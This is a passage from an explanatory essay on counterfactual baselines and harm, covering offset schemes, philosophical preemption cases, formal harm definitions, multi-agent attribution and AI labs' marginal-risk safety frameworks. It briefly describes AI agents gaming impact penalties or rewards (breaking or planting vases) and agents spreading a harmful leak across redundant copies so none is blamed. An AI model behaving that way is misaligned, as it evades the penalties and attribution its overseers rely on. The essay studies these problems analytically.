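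The evidence from a larger UN scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, is more mixed. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* reports that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. However, Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes a study that found that some projects received too many credits and others too few, and concluded that these errors may have cancelled out. If so, the total effect on the climate is less worrying, but a plant that earns more by making more waste still has an incentive to make it.

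### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Australia has since rewritten its offset rules. According to MinterEllison's *EPBC Act Reforms*, an official review found that most offsets had been averted-loss offsets, which often gave weak protection to habitat that may never have been at real risk. The new *National Environmental Standard (Environmental Offsets) 2026* came into force in August 2026. According to Allens' *Federal environmental reform*, it applies to decisions on individual projects from 1 December 2026 at the latest.

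Under the new standard, offsets must produce a net gain, not just avoid a net loss. Shea, Rafie and colleagues (2026), in *New National Environmental Standards for Offsets, Community Engagement and Data*, explain that assessors measure improvement against a baseline for the offset site, and net gain against a separate baseline for the damaged site. The Conservation Council (2026), commenting on the draft, described a shift away from averted loss and towards rehabilitation. This shift removes much of the reward for forecasting a decline at the offset site. But if assessors accepted a forecast of steep decline at the site a developer wants to clear, the damage would still look smaller.

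The UN has replaced its older schemes with the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, and in May 2025 it adopted a standard for the mechanism's baselines. Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market* describes baselines that start, for example, 10% below the emissions expected without the project and then fall by at least 1% over time. Martin Hession, chair of the body in charge, says in Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) that the cut is 1% a year. A July 2026 draft revision, UNFCCC's *Draft Standard* (2026), keeps the downward adjustment.

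A cut of this size can make up for modest exaggeration, but it would have done little about the Russian plant. 90% of the plant's inflated rate of 16.9% is still 15.2%, more than seven times the old rate of 2%. The standard also requires the forecast of emissions without the project to be conservative in the first place, and that requirement matters much more.

Participants in these schemes can influence their own baselines, unlike the agents in the AI examples. The Russian plants could raise theirs by making more waste, and developers can argue for a baseline that declines more steeply. The vase agent can't change its baseline, because it is a simulation of a world in which the agent never acted. An AI agent could influence its baseline if its designers estimated it from records of what happened while the agent was working.

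The reason for the damage also differs. The agent breaks the vase to avoid a penalty for having saved it, whereas the factories earned money from every rescue. They behaved more like an agent that loads extra vases onto the belt to be rewarded for taking them off. Removing the impact penalty would stop the first agent from breaking the vase, but the second would keep loading vases until someone changed what it was rewarded for.

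## Is someone harmed by a loss that was coming anyway?

The formulas so far assign zero harm to damage to anything the baseline already lists as lost, because the victim ends up no worse off than without the agent. But most people would say that a mugger who takes a man's wallet has harmed him, even if another mugger was waiting round the corner to take it. Philosophers have argued about such cases for years, and AI researchers have recently tried to write definitions of harm that handle them.

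Most of the argument concerns the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, takes "without it" to mean in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, that is, the one most similar to ours. That world is the baseline, and the harm is how much worse off she is than she would have been there.

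The account is popular partly because the alternatives handle simple cases poorly. One alternative defines harm as causing something bad in itself, such as pain or disease. Richens and colleagues point out that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though having the other half is not bad in itself.

### Batman and the cannonball

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley objected to the counterfactual account of harm with a story about Batman, who drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive. Batman would have died with or without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Bradley thinks it plainly did. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause brings about a loss that a second cause would otherwise have brought about.

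The main defence comes from Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*. According to Hanna, who largely endorses it, the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect but not overall. Surgery shows that the distinction is real, since a life-saving operation harms the patient in one respect by cutting her open but benefits her overall. We feel that the heart attack harmed Batman because in some respect it did, but he was going to lose everything it took from him anyway.

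It is harder to say in what respect the heart attack harmed Batman. If it was painful, it harmed him in that respect. On an earlier list of Bradley's, an event is harmful in one respect if it is bad in itself for the person, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. A painless heart attack meets none of these conditions, because the cannonball would have killed Batman anyway. Hanna therefore extends the list to events that belong to a group that together prevents something good. The heart attack and the cannonball together deprived Batman of the rest of his life, so the heart attack counts as harmful in one respect.

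Bradley concedes part of this. If Batman had known that he would die that second either way, he would have had little reason to care which event killed him. This supports the claim that the heart attack did no overall harm. It also explains why counting zero harm can seem sensible to someone planning ahead but outrageous to someone who sees the body afterward.

But Bradley thinks the defence fails on another case, from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. A furious coach chokes a philosopher. Without the anger management lessons he has been taking, he would have torn the philosopher limb from limb. On the counterfactual account, the choking was a benefit, so anyone could turn an assault into a benefit by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do something worse.

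Hanna proposes a different comparison. If the coach acted freely, we should compare the choking with a world in which he does nothing of that type, and his most basic intention determines the type. That intention was to hurt the philosopher, so we imagine a world in which he doesn't try to hurt him at all. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman replies with a case in which the coach sincerely believes that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If this coach hadn't been trying to hurt the philosopher, he would have tried to help him with the bat and injured him more badly. Hanna's comparison then implies, once again, that the choking was harmless.

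Immerman proposes comparing the act with doing nothing, which is the inaction baseline of AI impact measures. If the coach had done nothing, the philosopher would have gone on his way unhurt, so the choking was harmful. This comparison also keeps a benefit from being classed as a harm. Suppose a woman cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. On the usual counterfactual account, the kind words harm the friend, but compared with doing nothing they benefit her.

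However, this comparison works only when the worse alternative comes from the same person. If a second attacker had been standing behind the coach, the philosopher would have suffered even if the coach had done nothing, and the comparison alone would give a harm of zero. An AI agent with an inaction baseline is usually in this second situation, because the flood or the conveyor belt does its damage whatever the agent does.

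Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed that moral theory stop using the notion. Immerman quotes a 2019 article by Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg, who examined several repairs to the counterfactual account, found that none could handle preemption, and suggested giving up the account. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in another article titled *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails. Philosophers are still working on the problem. Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, blames the counterfactual account for evaluating every act by the same criterion. *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) argues that earlier work overlooked the real significance of these cases.

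Dropping the word "harm" may suit a moral philosopher, who can write about deaths, pain and broken promises instead. It is less useful to an engineer who has to set a numerical penalty, because whatever she calls it, she still has to decide whether to count a death that another cause was about to bring about.

### Ten deaths that count as zero

Richens and colleagues supply such a number. For a person who had outcome y after action a,

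harm = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y\* is an outcome the person might have had under the default action, and U is how good an outcome is for that person. P(y\* | a, y) is the probability of y\* under the default action, given what we learned about the person from seeing action a lead to y.

Their example of two treatments shows the effect of the condition. Half of patients would recover untreated, and each treatment saves 80%. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, while treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic to it.

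If a patient dies after treatment 1, we can infer that the treatment had no effect on him and that he would have died without it, so the harm is 0. If he dies after treatment 2, we learn only that he was allergic to it. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover untreated, so there is still a 50% chance that he would have lived without treatment, and the harm to him is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

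The table shows what happens to a hundred patients who take treatment 2.

| | Would have lived untreated | Would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic, so the drug kills them | 10 | 10 |
| Not allergic, so the drug cures them | 40 | 40 |

The ten patients in the top right-hand corner, whose deaths count as zero harm, are in Batman's position, because the drug killed them before the disease could. For a doctor deciding whether to give the drug, zero is defensible, since these patients would die either way. It is harder to defend if the disease would have taken a year to kill them, because U in this example records only whether a patient survives, so it leaves out the lost year.

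Richens and colleagues make an agent averse to harm by subtracting λ × harm from the patient's utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent prefers treatment 1. An agent that considered only survival would be indifferent between the two.

No clinical trial could confirm the figure of 0.1, because a trial would find 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug, regardless of which patients were allergic. If the allergy affected only patients who would have recovered untreated, the harm of treatment 2 would be 0.2. If it affected only patients who would have died untreated, the harm would be 0, although the drug would still have killed twenty people in every hundred. Sawant and Stensrud make the general objection that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect trial can only put limits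 on counterfactual harm.

What we can learn about an AI system is similarly limited. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) treat a system as if it had an internal model of cause and effect, and ask how much harm it believes its decisions cause. They find that an observer who sees only the system's behaviour can narrow the answer to a range, but generally can't determine it exactly.

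### Alice robs Bob first

Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by measuring harm along only some causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, which Eve would otherwise have stolen a moment later. Alice's theft affects Bob in two ways, by taking his clubs and by stopping Eve from taking them. The ordinary formula includes both effects. Bob has no clubs whether or not Alice steals them, so the harm is 0 − 0 = 0.

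The path-specific version blocks the path that runs through Eve. We again imagine that Alice doesn't steal the clubs, but we assume that Eve still does nothing, as in the actual case. Bob then keeps his clubs. If they are worth 1 to him, the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. Richens and colleagues call this the direct harm and the ordinary figure the total harm.

This comparison is meant to isolate what Alice's own act did to Bob. It can't be used to predict what Bob would have had, because the world it describes could never have come about. Eve was always going to act if Alice didn't.

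We can apply the same method to treatment 2 by fixing the disease's effect at what it actually was. The disease killed none of the allergic patients, because the drug killed them first. Without the drug, and with the disease still killing none of them, all twenty would have lived. The direct harm is therefore 0.2, twice the total harm, and with λ = 1 the treatment's score falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

But blocking a path doesn't always give the answer people want. Richens and colleagues show this with two stories that have the same causal model. In the first, Bob has two dollars, and Alice steals one, which stops Eve from stealing both. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him, and he dies without pain.

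Bob's best outcome counts as 2, the middle one as 1 and the worst as 0. In both stories Alice leaves Bob at 1. If she had not acted and Eve had been held back, he would have had 2, so the direct harm is 1. If she had not acted and Eve had been free to act, he would have had 0, so the total harm is zero. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the robbery, where Alice seems to harm Bob, and total harm for the shooting, where she seems not to.

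They defend this by saying that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because direct and total harm are different quantities that suit different purposes. They compare it to asking whether a drug works, which also makes no sense until someone specifies what to compare the drug with. This is reasonable, but the equations are the same for the robbery and the mercy killing, so whoever chooses the measure must already have judged the two acts differently. Richens and colleagues point to Alice's reason for shooting, which was to stop the torture, but the equations don't include that reason.

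### The drone and the refugees

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a definition of harm that doesn't involve choosing a path. In one of its examples, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Of two camps close together, one shelters refugees and the other belongs to rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell for certain which camp it has found. It considers only the refugees' expected welfare and drops the bomb, but the camp turns out to be the refugees'.

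The drone's reasoning is correct by its own standard. Let p be the probability that the camp it has found belongs to the rebels. If the drone does nothing, all the refugees die. If it bombs, they survive with probability p. Bombing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the camp is 99% likely to hold refugees. In effect, every refugee has a lost label, so killing them by mistake counts as no additional harm. The argument also assumes that the drone can only bomb or do nothing. If it could circle for another minute to identify the camp, or warn the refugees, their deaths would no longer be inevitable.

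Most of us would say that the drone harmed the refugees. To get this result, Beckers and colleagues begin with causation. The simplest test is whether the deaths would have failed to happen but for the bombing. This test finds no cause here, because the rebels would have killed the refugees instead. Beckers and colleagues replace it with a test of actual causation that Halpern developed. Applied to the drone, the test is that bombing, rather than holding fire, caused the refugees to die rather than live if:

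1. The drone did bomb the camp, and the refugees did die.
2. There is some set of other facts such that, if we keep them as they actually were and imagine the drone holding fire, the refugees live.
3. The proposed cause contains no irrelevant parts.

The rebels actually killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Beckers and colleagues analyze Batman's death the same way, keeping fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him.

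Their definition combines causation with a default utility, a level of well-being that the modeller sets for comparison with the outcome. An act harms someone if it leaves her below the default and doing it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. If the default for the refugees is staying alive, the bombing meets both conditions.

The default utility is meant to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no claim to them, so the default is having none and Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin had been Batman's caddie for years and received new clubs every season, the default might be different. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues would say that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, but not in European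 countries where nobody expects one.

Richens and colleagues handle these cases through the default action. They compare someone who has no duty to give Bob golf clubs with a person who gives him none, and a shop assistant who withholds clubs Bob has paid for with one who hands them over. Neither definition specifies what people are entitled to, so someone has to supply that for both.

Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the actual outcome is no better than what would really have happened under the alternative. They illustrate it with a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence. Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed that the collision didn't happen, Bob is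 unhurt, so the car harmed him. But without the swerve the car would in fact have collided with the vehicle, so this is not strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that the car did the right thing. Bob might answer that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered round the obstacle. Compared with that alternative, the car did strictly harm him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

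The drone's bombing of the refugees counts as strict harm. They would have died under either option, so the bombing did not save them from anything worse.

### Objections from both sides

Beckers and colleagues have two main objections to the rival definition. One is that under it, the default action can never be harmful. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug, the doctor has harmed him. But if following the guidelines is the default, the action and the baseline are the same, so the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and needn't be what the doctor ought to do. If we compare the drug with no treatment, the reaction counts as harm.

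That resolves the example, but the result depends heavily on the choice of default, so a hospital free to pick its own could make any standard practice look harmless.

The other objection is that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the result she wants. Beckers and colleagues accept that the right paths reproduce their own verdicts in the preemption examples, but they want a principled way of choosing them. As a rough guide, Richens and colleagues suggest leaving out paths that run through other agents' actions when asking whether an act was harmful in itself. This works for Alice and Eve, but the mercy killing shows that it can't be a general rule.

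In turn, Richens and colleagues accuse Beckers and colleagues of finding harm where there is none. They imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if we imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, the soldier lives. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier by staying on the bank.

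This is a serious objection, because the same step makes both the officer and the drone responsible. In both cases we assume away a threat that would have been carried out. Most people want to do this for the drone and not for the officer, perhaps because the drone did the killing while the officer only failed to prevent it, but the test of actual causation treats acts and omissions alike.

The two treatments raise a similar difficulty. Beckers and colleagues allow a comparison with any alternative action, so a patient who dies after treatment 1 may count as harmed because treatment 2 would have saved him. Twenty of every hundred patients die after treatment 1, and sixteen of those twenty are not allergic to treatment 2. By this comparison, treatment 1 harms sixteen patients in a hundred, though Richens and colleagues rate it as harmless. That may be fair if the doctor could have known which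 drug each patient needed, but it isn't what people usually mean by a harmful drug.

The default utility can also hide harm. Suppose Bob has one dollar, Alice steals some money through his credit card, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. If the default is having one dollar, Bob isn't below it, so by that standard Alice hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues argue that one person's kindness shouldn't cancel another person's theft. Under their measure, the direct harm from the theft is the full amount Alice stole.

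There is also a practical difference, because searching through every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed quickly becomes unmanageable as a model grows. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the models in disputes about harm to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt they will be, since even choosing a drug dose involves a continuous range of options.

Neither definition is clearly better, because each fails in different cases. People assigning blame in an inquiry have good reason to worry about the officer on the bank. A designer who wants to stop a drone from bombing refugees will worry more about a definition that counts zero harm when someone picks the wrong path.

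### A standard that moves

The circle Sawant and Stensrud found among three tuberculosis treatments is a different kind of problem. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (complete cure) and give each treatment the following invented results.

| Option | Results, with rank in brackets | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
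| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop an infection that resists even strong drugs (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop an infection that resists weak drugs (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics harms the patients who would have stayed at 4 but drop to 2. We don't know exactly who they are, but five sixths of patients would have been at 4 and half end at 2, so between a third and a half of all patients must be in both groups. At least as many patients gain as lose, so a hospital that decides by comparing those numbers will accept the switch. Switching from strong to weak antibiotics also harms between a third and a half of patients, and the hospital accepts that too. But weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would.

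One sixth of the patients in these figures would have died without treatment. When harm is measured against no treatment, nothing can harm them, and even the most resistant infection counts as a gain.

The circle depends on changing the baseline. Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the current standard of care, which changes whenever the hospital adopts a new drug. Patients' losses from the first switch become part of the baseline for the second, much as a falling vase becomes part of the stepwise baseline. There would be no circle if the hospital measured every option against no treatment. The share of patients harmed would then be zero for no treatment, at most a half for strong antibiotics and at least two thirds for weak ones. Richens and colleagues' formula also gives each option a single score when the default stays fixed, so it can't produce a circle either. But a fixed default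 always gets a harm score of zero, even though here it lets a sixth of the patients die.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer average utilities, which avoid the circle but make the ranking depend heavily on how the outcomes are scored. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

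### The falling boy and the hijacked plane

People disagree about preemption partly because they use the word "harm" to answer three different questions. Did the act cause a loss? How much worse off did it leave the victim? Was the act permitted? In the golf club story, Alice caused a loss by taking the clubs, and she had no right to take them, even though she left Bob no worse off than he would have been. A penalty of the form λ × harm, with total harm measured from a baseline, counts only how much worse off the victim is. When that amount is zero, an agent with no other restraint will behave as though the act were permitted.

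Courts often have to separate the question of whether a defendant is liable from the question of how much it owes. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a 14-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire. As he fell, he grabbed one of the company's electric wires, and the current killed him. The company argued that it shouldn't have to pay. The state's Supreme Court let the case go to a jury, but ruled that the damages had to reflect what would have happened to the boy without the current.

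Suppose his future earnings were worth 100 if he stayed healthy and 40 if he was seriously injured. If he would have regained his balance, the company owes 100. If he would have fallen and survived with serious injuries, it owes 40. If the fall would probably have killed him, it owes nothing for his death and only has to pay for any conscious suffering the shock caused. Nobody doubted that the electricity had killed him, and the ruling concerned the monetary value of his life when he touched the wire.

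The word "probably" matters because it rounds the odds, as the flood forecast did for the crates. Say the boy had a 60% chance of dying from the fall, a 30% chance of serious injury and a 10% chance of regaining his balance. His expected earnings were then 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 22, but a jury that found his death probable would award nothing for those lost earnings. This has little effect on how the company behaves, because it can't choose who touches its wires and hardly any of those people will already be falling. The rule would be much more dangerous if the company could pick its victims, as an agent choosing among labelled crates can.

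A 2005 German law allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Defenders argued that the passengers on a hijacked plane would die within minutes anyway. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down on 15 February 2006. It held that a state which kills innocent passengers to save others treats them as mere objects, and that the constitution protects life and dignity however long a person has left to live.

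The court also thought nobody could be sure the passengers were doomed, because the minister would have to decide within minutes, with patchy information about what was happening on board. But its main argument doesn't depend on this uncertainty. The court would have forbidden shooting the passengers down even if they were certain to die and the measured harm was close to zero.

This position can leave people on the ground to die. If a hundred passengers have ten minutes to live and the plane is heading for a thousand people, shooting it down shortens the passengers' lives by about seventeen hours in total and saves a thousand people. The people on the ground also have a right to life, and the court accepted that the state must protect them, but only by means that respect the passengers' rights too. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will find this hard to accept.

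The court held, however, that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up. (It still found the law unconstitutional in this case, because the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose.) The passengers and the attackers may have the same number of minutes left, so a baseline doesn't distinguish between them. The court expressly left open whether someone who shot down a plane full of passengers anyway would be guilty of a crime.

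## What if several agents each treat the others' damage as given?

In most of the cases so far, one agent made a choice while something outside its control, such as a flood, was about to cause the same loss. When several agents act at once, each can treat the others' damage like the flood, as a loss that will happen anyway. Every agent may predict the others correctly, conclude correctly that its own act makes no difference, and go ahead. None of them then counts the damage they do together as harm it caused.

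### Two shooters

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. X's marginal harm, the difference his own act makes given what everyone else does, is 0 because Y's bullet would have killed Parfit anyway. Y's marginal harm is 0 for the same reason. The shots are simultaneous, so this isn't preemption. If neither man had fired, Parfit would have lived.

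A more accurate forecast was enough to protect the crates, once the accounts listed them at 0.3 instead of 0, but it helps much less here. Suppose each shooter misses 10% of the time, independently of the other. Parfit dies with probability 0.99 if both fire and 0.90 if only one does, so each man's marginal harm is 0.09. These harms add up to 0.18, which leaves 0.81 of the 0.99 probability of death attributed to neither man.

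Parfit still measures an act's harm against what would have happened without it, so he accepts that neither X nor Y harms him, in the sense that matters when choosing between acts. But he holds that an act can still be wrong if it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". On this view, X and Y act wrongly because together they kill him.

This answer needs a rule for who belongs to the group. Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, yet Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y without Astaire.

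The rule is hard to apply when there are more causes than are needed to produce the harm. Suppose five factories pour waste into a river, and the waste from any four would kill the fish. The fish would have lived if any two factories had held back, so there are ten smallest groups and no obvious reason to pick one over the others. Parfit noticed the problem in a similar case about a rescue. The philosopher Björn Petersson points to the general difficulty that something other than marginal contribution has to determine who belongs to the group, and it isn't clear what.

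Four years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gave up his answer. He writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He now asks what each shooter had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each thought he was ending a life, and each is guilty of attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each man's agreement made the other's shot more likely when the death wasn't yet certain. If each merely expected the other to fire, even a slight chance that the other wouldn't is a reason to hold back, since holding back can't make things worse.

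In the remaining case, each man is certain the other will shoot, but they have made no agreement, as may happen in a firing squad. Here Parfit says only that some of their motives may deserve blame. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the group view and suggests that intentions separate the permissible acts from the wrong ones. This may be right about people, but an impact penalty compares only outcomes.

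### Dividing up a death

We could instead divide the total harm among everyone who helped cause it. The usual method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A cause's Shapley value is the amount of harm it adds when the causes arrive one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose there are n causes, at least two, and each is enough to kill. Only the first to arrive adds anything, and each cause comes first in 1/n of the orders, so

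marginal contribution of each cause = 1 − 1 = 0

Shapley share of each cause = 1/n

The shares add up to 1, so the whole death is now in the accounts, half of it under each shooter's name.

However, an agent can't tell from its share whether it may shoot. If a designer used the share as a penalty, the penalty would shrink as the group grew. With λ = 5, a lone shooter loses 5 points, and each of a hundred shooters loses 0.05. An agent that gains one point from the killing would hold back in a group of four, where it loses 1.25, and fire in a group of six, where it loses 0.83, so it would have a good reason to recruit helpers. In his 1988 draft, Parfit rejects the same idea about blame. He thinks blame is not a fixed quantity to be shared out, so his two murderers don't each deserve half of what a single murderer would.

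Two people can also have equal shares when only one of them has done wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked Parfit into drinking poison, and he will die in pain within minutes. Y can save someone else's life by an act that also kills Parfit at once, without pain. Parfit thinks Y ought to do it. The poison and Y's act are each enough to kill him, so X and Y each get a share of one half, as in the shooting. We could give Y a share of 0 because Y would never have acted without the poison, but that puts the moral judgement into the calculation.

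Counting equal shares can also lead you to the wrong choice. Suppose a hundred miners will live if four people stand on a platform that works a lift. Four people are already going, and you could either join them or save ten other people by yourself. As one of five on the platform, your share would be twenty lives, so if you maximise your share you join them, and the ten people die unnecessarily. Now suppose only three others can come, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share on the platform would be twenty-five, so you go elsewhere, and the hundred miners die. Comparing marginal contributions gives the right answer both times, since joining adds 0 lives against 10 in the first case and 100 against 50 in the second.

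This is a strong argument for marginal thinking when one person chooses and the others' acts really are fixed. The shooters example shows what can go wrong when everyone treats everyone else's acts as fixed.

### Redundant AI agents

Redundancy is common in groups of AI agents, and someone could create it on purpose. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a system for recording what such groups do and investigating the harm they cause. Their main worry is what they call attribution laundering, or spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause, one without which the harm wouldn't have happened.

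Suppose three agents can all publish a confidential file, and each will do so if the others don't. An investigator replays the recorded run with one agent removed and lets the other two carry on. The file still gets out, so the effect of removing that agent is 0, and the same goes for the other two. Removing all three agents keeps the file secret, so the effect of removing the group is 1. Sardianos and colleagues turn this gap into a number:

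ρ = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all the agents

For the leaked file, ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. Now suppose the leak needed one agent to find the file, another to decrypt it and a third to post it. Removing any one of them would have stopped it, so ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. The Shapley shares are one third each in both cases, so the difference between the cases shows up only in ρ. This is a good reason to report ρ next to the shares, as the proposal does. A value near 1 shows that the combination of agents produced the harm, so the zeros for individual agents no longer seem to clear them of responsibility.

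The investigator can also look for individual causes by assuming that the other agents act as they actually did, the same method that identified the drone as a cause of the refugees' deaths. Suppose the first agent published the file while the other two stood by. If the investigator removes the first agent and keeps the other two idle, the file stays secret. The investigator would then report that the first agent was a cause, and that showing this required keeping the other two idle.

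HANSARD also includes a warning that works before the harm is complete. It flags important actions that could reach their result through several interchangeable agents, none of them essential. But companies also run spare agents in case one fails, and that arrangement looks exactly the same. Sardianos and colleagues say that ρ still needs calibrating and that their proposal is a design, not yet a working system. They also don't want HANSARD to issue verdicts, because a study with human subjects found that no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

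Preventing these gaps may be better than investigating them. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) count an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. By this standard neither of Parfit's shooters is responsible, since neither could have saved the victim alone.

Their example has three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. If the factories all choose at once, none of them can guarantee that the fish survive, so none is ever responsible. If they choose in turn, six of the eight possible sequences kill fish, and the last factory could have prevented only two of those six. But if one company controls the second and third factories, it can always ensure that the three loads go to different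 lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die.

Mohsen and Naumov say that an arrangement has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every possible harm. They prove that whenever reassigning the decisions can achieve this, k agents are enough, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such an arrangement. Under two-oversight, one faulty agent can't cause the harm while the other does its job. Nor can a responsible agent use the excuse that "it would have happened anyway", because each could have stopped it. Not every task allows two-oversight. For example, no division of the three factories makes two agents responsible for every possible harm.

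### Models judged against their rivals

When assessing how dangerous a new model may be, many of the companies that build the most advanced AI models look at marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. When companies use one another's models as baselines, each treats the others' damage as given.

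As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

Meta's framework, from February 2025, is the closest to the two-shooter case. It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally capable models and either would be enough for an attack, neither model is critical by that test. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

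Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". That last condition keeps OpenAI more careful than its rival, but the minimum it sets still falls when the rival's safeguards are weaker. If a rival's safeguards rate 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8, the condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 3.

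In its September 2025 version, Google DeepMind allows weaker security for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". It argues that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the version in force since July 8, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's regular risk reports now assess overall risk as well as marginal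 risk.

### Why companies use marginal risk

There are good reasons to measure risk this way. Catastrophes are rare, so a model's total risk is very hard to estimate, but comparing two models is easier. The comparison also directs effort to where it helps. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable for models that are more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, then blocking that help in a second model, like joining the miners' platform as the fifth person, takes time and money and may protect nobody.

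If only careful companies keep burdensome promises, they may also lose ground to careless competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of Anthropic's new policy, quotes an earlier warning that commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone and end up binding only responsible actors.

These arguments work only if the added risk is small, and that depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a hundred people want help with an attack, and a rival's unguarded model would help them just as well. If ninety of them know about it and would switch, a company that drops its own safeguards helps ten more attackers. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is the most dangerous or can easily switch to it, and they point out that two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

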